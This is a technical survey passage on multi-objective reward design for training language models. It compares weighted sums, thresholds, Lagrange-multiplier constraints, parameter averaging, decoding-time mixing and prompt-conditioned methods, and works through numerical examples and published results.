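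MOA then keeps the largest set of answers that the pivot and the weighted total rank in the same order, and gives the others an advantage of zero. Suppose style is the pivot, and four answers have style scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and weighted totals of 1.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.4. The two rankings agree without the second answer, so the policy learns nothing from that answer, even though it has the highest total despite its weak style.

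MOA calculates its weights entirely from the recent trend in each reward, so a developer cannot choose to give knowledge the most weight, for example. It favours whichever reward is currently improving fastest, which Liao and colleagues describe as the easiest to learn at that moment. SAW and SA-MRPO do roughly the opposite, moving weight towards rewards that the policy has not yet mastered. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MOA scored 21.0% higher than GPT-4o on RoleMRC, a role-playing test. But the training also added written reasoning and sample answers from a stronger model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

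### How GDPO performs in other researchers' tests

The papers on SAW and CorrGRPO both used GDPO as a baseline, and their results comparing it with GRPO are more mixed than those of Liu and colleagues.

| Test | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
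| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Of these differences, only GDPO's lead of more than nine points in Wang and colleagues' mathematics test is large enough to matter. That test combined an easy reward with a hard one, so GDPO may help most when rewards differ in difficulty. All three groups were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune GDPO carefully, but they had little reason to tune GRPO carefully either.

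*Two is better than one* (2026) gives more direct support. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with one reward for format and agreement among answers and another for the model's own confidence, and compared two versions that differed only in normalisation. With separate normalisation, accuracy stayed near its peak, while in the other version it peaked early and then declined. The paper's explanation is that differences in scale change the mix when the raw rewards are added, whereas separate normalisation lets the weights control it as intended.

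By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that four variants of GDPO all failed to beat a baseline with a single combined reward. Its explanation is that standardising five rewards side by side diluted the signal for correctness. These runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself, because only one of the four used the standard method. Of the others, one was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory. The collection advises giving secondary rewards only when an answer is correct, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' own results for the conditioned length reward.

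## When does a threshold work better than a weighted sum?

A threshold works better when an answer must be good enough in several respects and the developer can define good enough for each. A weighted sum sets no minimum for any quality, so a high score on one can always make up for a low score on another. Normalising each reward or adjusting its weight during training changes how large the high score must be, but it can still make up for the low one.

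### What ideal training on a weighted sum produces

Suppose that every reward model scores whole answers. For one prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the starting policy's probability of writing answer *y*, π(*y*) the trained policy's probability, and *S*(*y*) the weighted sum of the answer's scores. With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[S(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad S(y)=\sum_k w_k R_k(y)$$

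The policy that maximises this has a simple and well-known formula:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(weighted sum / β). Dividing by *Z*, the total of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no policy does better, solve this formula for *S*(*y*), which gives β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*, and put the result into the first equation. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

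$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

Here too, only the ratios *w<sub>k</sub>*/β matter. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but the formula shows which answers a given set of weights favours.

### Three answers that no weights can rank correctly

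Suppose a policy is equally likely to give each of three answers to a question. One is accurate but omits nearly everything, one covers everything but is false, and one is moderately good in both respects. The table shows the ideal result for weights of 0.5 and β = 0.05, and the result if the reward were instead the lower of the two scores.

| Answer | Factuality | Completeness | Weighted sum | Probability after training | Lower score | Probability after training |
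|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but empty | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 42% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Complete but false | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 42% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 16% | 0.45 | over 99.9% |

Changing the weights does not help. The balanced answer's total is 0.45 times the sum of the two weights. The larger weight is at least half of that sum, so one of the lopsided answers always has a total of at least 0.5 times the sum. The balanced answer would be the most likely only if both weights were negative, which would penalise accuracy and completeness. Weakening the KL penalty makes the balanced answer even less likely, and at β = 0.01 its probability falls to 0.3%.

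A minimum rule, which rewards each answer according to its lower score, selects the balanced answer. A floor of 0.4 on each score also selects it, because no other answer passes both floors.

Average scores hide the problem. Training on the weighted sum raises the policy's average on each quality from 0.483 to 0.492, but the share of answers that pass both floors drops from 33% to 16%. A policy that always gave the balanced answer would average only 0.45 on each quality, so it would look worse by this measure. The share of answers that pass matters more here because a person who asks the question once gets only one answer.

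Sources appear to disagree about whether weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front because the claim is true of average scores but not of individual answers. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that weighted sums find only the convex part of the front, so they miss solutions lying in a dent. But if a policy may choose at random among answers, its average scores can fall anywhere on the line between those answers' scores, which fills in every dent. Each point on the front of average scores is then favoured by some weighted sum. Even for averages, the claim assumes ideal training. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, note that a 2023 analysis of when weighted sums can recover the full front relies on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability.

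A threshold helps much less when good balanced answers exist. If the balanced answer scored 0.55 on both qualities, equal weights would already make it the most likely answer, with a probability of 58%. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which improves the software around a language model instead of the model itself, reports a similar case. Its method can find solutions in a dent, but in the last round of one test a single design was best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off left to make.

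### Rules that depend on the weakest score

The minimum rule has a more general form, *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which gives each quality an ideal value *z<sub>k</sub>* and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

$$\min_y\ \max_k\ \alpha_k\,\big(z_k-R_k(y)\big)$$

With ideal values of 1 and equal weights α, the three answers have largest shortfalls of 1, 1 and 0.55, so the balanced one wins. Changing the weights α can reach every part of the front, including the dents. However, only one score counts at a time, so the training signal changes abruptly when another score becomes the weakest. According to the survey, this makes learning slow. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed rules of this kind often make training unstable in robotics. Their method uses a smoother approximation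 whenever the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions.

#### Switching between two scores

Meta used a threshold to train its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and a rule that chooses between their scores:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

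Here *R<sub>s</sub>* is the safety score and *R<sub>h</sub>* the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.10 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.20 and 0.60. An equal-weight sum ranks the first higher, by 1.05 to 0.80. Meta's rule ranks the second higher, by 0.60 to 0.10. Meta then converted the chosen score to a logarithmic scale, standardised it and subtracted a KL penalty.

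Near the threshold, the rule can give a less safe answer a higher reward. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while an answer that passes the safety threshold but has a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. Once an answer to an untagged prompt passes the threshold, making it safer doesn't raise its reward. Helpfulness never affects the reward on tagged prompts.

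How well the threshold works also depends on how well the safety model separates safe answers from unsafe ones. At a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the answers it flagged in Meta's test set were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones. The switch therefore relies heavily on the tags on risky prompts. Meta's final models went through other stages of training, so their results do not isolate the effect of the switch.

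#### Transforming the scores before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept the addition but changed what they added. For each quality they chose a reference answer that is just good enough, and replaced the raw score with

$$u(y)=\sum_k \log\sigma\big(R_k(y)-R_k^{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

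As in the pairwise loss, σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability, so each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on that quality. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every quality.

In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Each answer's raw scores add up to the same total, about 4.4, so an equal-weight sum ranks them equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so at β = 1 the transformed reward favours the first answer by a factor of about 1.8.

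The transformation also removes most of the incentive to improve a score that is already high. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer ten times as likely under the raw score at β = 1, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed score. Unlike a floor, though, the transformation still lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another. An answer with chances of 60% and 99% has a product of 0.594, which is higher than the 0.563 for an answer with 75% on both.

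Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed sum gave more answers that beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. It did so even when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point. Over-optimisation is unlikely there, so the researchers attribute that part of the gain to requiring both qualities to be good. Further from the starting point, the weighted sum did much worse. When they trained on one quality at a time, raw scores also produced more lists and more advice to consult a professional, the habit Bai and colleagues had seen in 2022.

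The measure of success favours the new method because, like the method, it requires both qualities to reach a set level. The evaluating model was larger than the reward models but was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

### Constraints that adjust the weights during training

A developer can also state a floor and let the training algorithm find the weight that meets it. The algorithm gives each floor *b<sub>k</sub>* a *Lagrange multiplier* λ<sub>k</sub>, which serves as that reward's weight, and updates it after each batch:

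$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(b_k-\bar R_k)\big)$$

Here *R̄<sub>k</sub>* is the policy's current average score and η is a step size. The weight rises while the average is below the floor and falls once it is above. With a floor of 0.80, an average of 0.76 and a step size of 1, the weight rises by 0.04.

*Safe RLHF* applied this method to language models in 2023, with a limit on harm instead of a floor on quality. A cost model gave harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The original goal was to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every answer, the researchers constrained the average instead:

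$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[C]+d$$

*J<sub>R</sub>* is the average helpfulness score, *C* is the cost of an answer, θ stands for the policy's parameters, and *d* sets how strict the limit is.

A threshold on the average is much weaker than a threshold on every answer. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. In the three-answer example, the untrained policy already averages 0.483 on both qualities, so floors of 0.4 on the averages would leave both multipliers at zero and the policy unchanged.

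For any fixed multiplier, the policy again maximises a weighted sum. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) relies on this to reduce a limit on average cost to a search for one number, which it then uses to steer a model after training. A constraint on averages is therefore a way to find weights, so it cannot select answers that no weighted sum would select.

A threshold can still be useful for finding the weights. Wu and colleagues' question-answering policy had a factuality score of 0.816 at a relevance weight of 0.3 and 0.760 at 0.4. If factuality falls evenly between those settings, a developer who wants the most relevant answers with factuality of at least 0.80 would need a relevance weight of about 0.33. A Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts the weighting during training to meet the threshold, could find that balance in one run.

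In *Safe RLHF*, three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers. People who compared the final model with the original, Alpaca-7B, also rated the final model more helpful. Each round used newly collected preferences, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

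A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. If both methods used the same KL penalty, ideal training with some fixed weight should have matched the adjustable multiplier. The best fixed weight may not have been among the seven tested, or changing the weight during training may have helped the policy learn, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

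### When a combined reward rises too far

A ceiling on a reward model's score can be as useful as a floor, because it can prevent over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how answers often improve for a while and then get worse as the score continues to rise. With several reward models, each can reach this point at a different time, so stopping training early enough for one may be too early for another.

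Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference. The other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

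Training on each of the two rewards separately, without a KL penalty, first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The reward value at the peak is called the *proxy point*. A surface fitted to predict the evaluation score from both rewards together peaked at different values from the two separate proxy points. The proposed explanation is that the rewards are correlated, so pushing one up also moves the other. This makes it unsafe to test each reward model alone and use the resulting limits together. The experiment covered only one pair of rewards, so it does not show how the shift depends on the strength of the correlation.

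Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original while bringing each average reward to its joint proxy point:

$$\max_\pi\ -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_k]=\theta_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here θ<sub>k</sub> is the target for reward *k*. Because each reward must match its target exactly, its multiplier can become negative and pull the reward back down if the reward overshoots. This matters when rewards are correlated, because one can keep rising after its own weight has reached zero.

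The method with exact targets scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. A version that only required each reward to reach its target did almost as well, but the intent reward drifted past its proxy point. A third version, which maximised the rewards while keeping each below its proxy point, did worse, probably because training was less stable. When training lasted three times as long as planned, the method with exact targets also degraded less than PPO with fixed weights.

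The targets had to be accurate, as setting them 10% too low or too high made the results worse. Joint proxy points worked better than separate ones. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets during a single run, which saved computation but still required repeated access to the evaluation score. In practice, that score would have to come from people or from a judge that the policy has not learned to exploit.

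*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that, in tests with PPO, combining several reward models conservatively, so that no single one is trusted too much, always reduced over-optimisation compared with using one.

### Tests on newer models

The 2023 and 2024 experiments used models that are now outdated, and newer tests support thresholds less clearly. Lu and Jiang trained small models to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared nine ways of combining these objectives, including a plain weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers and a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule.

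On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weighted sum made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives. Lagrange multipliers and the Tchebycheff rule both reached about 0.44, but they protected accuracy largely by giving up conciseness. Their answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, which reached 0.42.

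On Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted sum was the only method that improved some objectives while worsening another. Its accuracy fell 20 points from its peak, while multipliers and the Tchebycheff rule improved all three objectives. With GRPO as the training algorithm, however, the weighted sum no longer had this problem on that model. The benefit of a threshold therefore depends on the model and the algorithm as well as on the objectives. The comparison of all the methods used a single run of each, and the weighted sum's final accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

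COVER uses a different kind of threshold. In a small step of ideal training, a reward's average changes in proportion to its covariance with the weighted sum, so a reward improves only if answers with a high total also tend to score well on it. COVER raises a reward's weight when a similar covariance, between the reward and the advantage, falls below a target. With the highest target that Lu and Jiang tried, the accuracy weight grew to 74% of the total. Accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435 over three runs, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

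Their summarisation test is closer to the conflict between factuality and completeness. With a weighted sum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, but their coverage of it dropped from 0.241 to 0.054. A minimum coverage for each summary would exclude such results. COVER, which monitors only the direction of training, did not prevent the collapse.

GRPO's normalisation can cancel a rising multiplier just as it can cancel a fixed weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examines applying the multipliers either to the rewards before GRPO calculates advantages or to advantages calculated separately for each reward. The second method prevents this cancellation, as GDPO does.

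*CAPO* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for adjustable multipliers. It compares methods for making language model agents accurate while keeping them within set limits. Adjustable multipliers reliably kept the agents within the limits across different kinds of task, while fixed weights and GRPO with fixed penalties did not. But CAPO used the multipliers to rewrite the agents' instructions without changing the model's parameters, so it does not test training a policy with multipliers.

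### What a threshold requires

A threshold works only if a given score means roughly the same thing for every prompt. The pairwise loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 5 from every score for another. A floor of zero would then be easier to meet on the first prompt than on the second. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw scores. They had to set a separate reference for each prompt, based on the starting policy's answers.

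The cost model in *Safe RLHF* did not have this problem because it also learned from labels that marked each answer as safe or unsafe, which made zero the boundary between the two. Wu and colleagues' relevance and factuality models have a natural zero for the same reason, but their completeness model does not. A yes-or-no rubric judge also has a natural zero, although its mistakes still shift the effective threshold. If a factuality model wrongly flags 15% of true sentences, a policy that writes only true sentences will have an average of 85% pass, so it cannot meet a floor of 90%.

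When a floor on an average is out of reach, its multiplier keeps rising until that reward outweighs everything else. Something similar happened when Moskovitz and colleagues set their targets 10% too high. The policy raised the rewards past the point where they were useful, despite the KL term. They also limited the multipliers to a fixed range to keep training stable. A floor on each answer, like any conditioned reward, instead provides no training signal when no sampled answer reaches it.

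Even when a constraint can be met, training is not guaranteed to meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* cannot formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit. The policy and the multipliers also react to each other and may keep oscillating. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the standard convergence theory covers the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer would use the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a modified update.

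Somebody also has to choose the threshold. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the policy exceeded its cost limit and fell afterwards, as intended. But a looser limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, much as a lower weight would have. The researchers set the limit at 1.495 because it gave a good balance between the two. That number is on the scale of one particular cost model, so it is no easier to interpret than a weight. A requirement that at most 2% of answers contain a false statement would be easier to interpret, but only with a detector accurate enough to measure it.

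The right threshold may also differ between questions. For example, the passages about the Costa Concordia did not give the cost of raising the ship, so a policy would have to invent a figure to meet a threshold that required one. If there were also a strict threshold on factuality, no answer to that question would pass.

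## Can the balance be changed without training again?

The balance can be changed without training again if the developer has trained suitable models beforehand. The weights in Wu and colleagues' method take effect only during training, and each run took about 15 hours on two GPUs. Trying five values for each of two weights would take 25 runs, or 375 hours, and a balance between two of those settings would need another run. Developers can avoid most of these runs by training one policy per reward and mixing the policies afterwards, or by training a single policy that takes the desired balance as part of its prompt. In automatic tests, these methods work reasonably well on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It is much less certain that users can choose weights that give them the answers they want.

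### Averaging the parameters of trained policies

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate policy on each reward, always from the same starting model, and then averaged the policies' parameters. If θ<sub>i</sub> stands for all the parameters of the policy trained on reward *i*, the blended policy has the parameters

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

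Two rewards require two training runs, no matter how many values of λ people later want to use. Changing λ requires only arithmetic on the two policies' stored parameters, and the blended policy takes no more compute to run than either original.

Neural networks are not linear, so the average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. The method relies on a property called *linear mode connectivity*, which here means that the blend scores at least as well on every reward as the same average of the separate policies' scores:

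$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If one policy scores 0.9 for factuality and the other 0.5, an equal blend should score at least 0.7. Rame and colleagues found that this held in their experiments, where the policies shared a pretrained starting point and stayed fairly close to it. It does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

In one experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news using two reward models with conflicting goals, one scoring completeness and the other factuality. As they moved λ from 0 to 1, the blends traced a curve much like the one from separate training runs with different weights. To compare the curves, they measured the area between each and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. The areas for blending and retraining were 0.367 and 0.340 respectively on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. Blending was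 about as good as retraining in these two tests.

Other groups found parameter averaging weaker. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a conversational assistant based on Llama 2 7B and found that retraining consistently beat averaging.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, explain why averaging isn't guaranteed to work. Two networks can behave identically but have different parameters. Part of a language model multiplies two matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the result unchanged, just as 2 × 3 and −2 × −3 both equal 6. But averaging 2 with −2 and 3 with −3 gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Policies fine-tuned from the same model are unlikely to differ this much, so this example probably doesn't explain the losses in practice. Shi and colleagues also prove that the ideal policy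 for a weighted sum may not be among the blends. Even if it is, the best λ may differ from the weight the user wants to give the reward. In an image captioning test, however, Rame and colleagues found that setting λ equal to the desired weight was close to the best choice.

Xie and colleagues' 2025 blending method followed the desired weights closely on Wu and colleagues' reward models, though only with the small T5-large policy.

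### Combining predictions as the text is written

Shi and colleagues also start with one policy per reward, but they leave the parameters alone and combine the policies' predictions. At each position in an answer, every policy assigns a probability to each possible next token. Their method, multi-objective decoding, picks the token with the largest weighted product:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \prod_i \pi_i(a\mid s_t)^{w_i},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

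Suppose the answer so far is "Meighen succeeded Borden in July 1920", and the next token is either a full stop or a comma that introduces more detail.

| | Full stop | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the relevance policy | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability from the completeness policy | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Product with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

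With equal weights the answer continues, and with a relevance weight of 0.9 it stops. The change happens at a relevance weight of 0.75.

The rule follows from the formula for the ideal policy under a weighted sum. If every policy is ideal for its own reward, and all of them started from the same model with the same β, then for a whole answer *y*

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_iR_i(y)\Big)$$

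The right-hand side is the ideal policy for the weighted sum, which would otherwise need its own training run. The method is an approximation because it applies the rule to one token at a time, and the best next token may not lead to the best complete answer. Real policies also fall short of the ideal, although Shi and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can worsen the result.

In a test on Llama 2 7B with equally weighted rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved a total reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging. It did worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness against humour, but in a summarisation test it was generally better than both retraining and parameter averaging. Its main disadvantage is that every policy has to run for every token, so three rewards require roughly three times the computation. It needs less memory if the policies are adapters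 on one shared model.

The policies can differ in size if they use the same set of tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model for programming with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback about answer quality.

| Weights (code, safety, feedback) | Programming | Mathematics | General reasoning | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
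| Code model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Feedback model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

Putting more weight on the code model improved programming, and at a weight of 0.75 the combination programmed better than the code model alone. But with equal weights, it programmed worse than any of the three models alone. A combination's results do not always lie between those of its parts, so a developer has to test the settings before offering them. The theory doesn't fully cover this case, because the code model learned from examples rather than from a reward.

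A later method, described in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), sets the weights automatically during generation. For each block of text, it estimates the worst-case weights across the objectives, much like a rule that rewards an answer according to its lowest score. The paper reports that this protected the worst-scoring objective better than equal weights did in tests with up to ten objectives, though both approaches did worse as the number of objectives grew. Generation took less than 4.5% longer than with similar decoding methods. The method is useful when nobody knows which weights to choose, but it doesn't let a user ask for a particular balance.

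### Putting the desired balance in the prompt

A single policy can also learn to produce different balances on request. Yang and colleagues score each answer in an existing set with several reward models and write the scores into the prompt. They then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a model to reproduce the answer that earned those scores. After training, a prompt with a high score for helpfulness and a moderate one for humour should produce an answer of that kind.

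Few existing answers score well on every reward, so Yang and colleagues add further rounds of training. The model writes new answers to prompts that ask for the maximum on all rewards but one, and the reward models score the results. The model then trains on these answers, except those that score below a threshold on every reward.

Users still need a way to turn weights into target scores. With *N* rewards, Yang and colleagues set the target for reward *i* to

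$$\text{target}_i=\begin{cases}r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge \frac{1}{N}\\[4pt] r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two rewards range from −2 to 2 and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their targets are 2 and −0.4. Equal weights give both rewards a target of 2. A simpler rule would set each target's position in the range in proportion to its weight, but equal weights would then give both rewards a mediocre target of 0. The simpler rule did worse in the paper's tests.

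For two rewards and five weightings, retraining with reinforcement learning took 1,477 GPU hours, parameter averaging took 623, and Rewards-in-Context took between 54 and 153, depending on the number of extra rounds. Rewards-in-Context also achieved better trade-offs than both, as measured by the reward models used in training. In summarisation, this advantage may partly reflect different starting points. The original Llama 2 model wrote faithful summaries, and the fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning made them less faithful. Yang and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context could recover this ability, while the other two methods could not.

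When users set target scores, they can request a combination that no answer achieves, and the output can then be unpredictable. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requesting a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest score for helpfulness and almost the lowest for verbosity, when a few words may not be enough for a helpful summary. The paper criticises an earlier method, SteerLM, for this, but the problem also seems to apply to Rewards-in-Context, where equal weights request the maximum on every reward.

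Their own method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts the weights themselves in the prompt. Weights cannot be unreachable in the same way, because among the answers a policy can write, one always has the highest weighted sum. The weights for helpfulness and verbosity form a direction (*v*₁, *v*₂) with *v*₁² + *v*₂² = 1, and a negative *v*₂ favours shorter answers. Training repeats three steps:

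1. For each question, choose five directions at random and have the policy write 16 answers for each.
2. Keep the answer with the highest weighted sum for each direction.
3. Fine-tune a model on the kept answers, with the direction written in the system prompt.

Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 62 and 40. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), the totals are 20.0 and 25.6, so the model trains on the shorter answer. With (1, 0), which ignores verbosity, it trains on the longer one.

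Wang, Lin and colleagues applied four rounds of this to Mistral-7B, at about 60 GPU hours each. When scored by their reward model, the result offered better trade-offs than SteerLM and a DPO model trained from the same starting point and data. When GPT-4-turbo judged the answers, the new model still beat SteerLM but was only about level with the DPO model. They suggest that GPT-4-turbo and their reward model judge answers differently. A user who asks for more helpfulness therefore gets more of what the reward model scores as helpful, which may not be what the user had in mind. Verbosity is also easy to control because it depends mainly on length, so this experiment doesn't show that a number in the prompt can control something as hard to detect as factual accuracy.

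### MODPO on Wu and colleagues' question-answering data

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which extends DPO to several rewards. MODPO reduces the compute needed for each training run but still requires a separate run for every weighting. The paper's main question-answering experiments used the dataset and reward models released by Wu and colleagues, so they are the closest test of whether the original findings hold for a larger policy.

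Suppose the overall preference reward has a weight of *w* and one error-type reward *R* has a weight of 1 − *w*. The formula for the ideal policy can be solved for the preference reward:

$$R_{\text{pref}}(y)=\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-(1-w)R(y)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Putting this expression into the pairwise loss gives

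$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta-(1-w)\,\Delta R}{w}\right)$$

Here Δ is the preferred answer's value of log(π/π₀) minus the rejected answer's, and Δ*R* is the same difference in the error-type score. With *w* = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

At the start of training, Δ is zero. Suppose *w* is 0.4 and *R* measures relevance. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher for relevance, the number in brackets is −3 and the loss is 3.05, so training strongly favours that answer. If it scores 2 points lower, the number is +3 and the loss is only 0.05, so training barely favours it. So the error-type reward determines how much the policy learns from each human choice. However, the loss uses one score for each whole answer, which discards the information about where an error occurs.

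#### Results with two rewards

Zhou and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, which has about nine times as many parameters as Wu and colleagues' T5-large. They first fine-tuned it on the human-written answers, then combined the overall preference reward with one other reward, for relevance, factuality or completeness. The preference weight was 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, and could not be zero because the loss divides by it. For comparison, they trained policies with PPO on the same weighted sums.

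MODPO gave better trade-offs than PPO for all three error types, at a similar distance from the starting policy. The difference was clearest for relevance and factuality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the +1 and −1 scores of those two reward models add noise to PPO's updates, whereas the completeness model gives a continuous score. Raising the weight on an error type did not significantly reduce the overall preference score. Each MODPO policy took 9.4 GPU hours and each PPO policy took 34.0, so four weightings of one pair took about 38 GPU hours instead of 136.

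These results support the claim that weights still have the intended effect on a larger policy, but only as measured by reward models. The same models supplied the training signal and the test scores, and there was no human evaluation. Zhou and colleagues also tested each policy every tenth of a pass through the data and plotted only the results that lay on a front, so the curves for both methods show the best of many versions.

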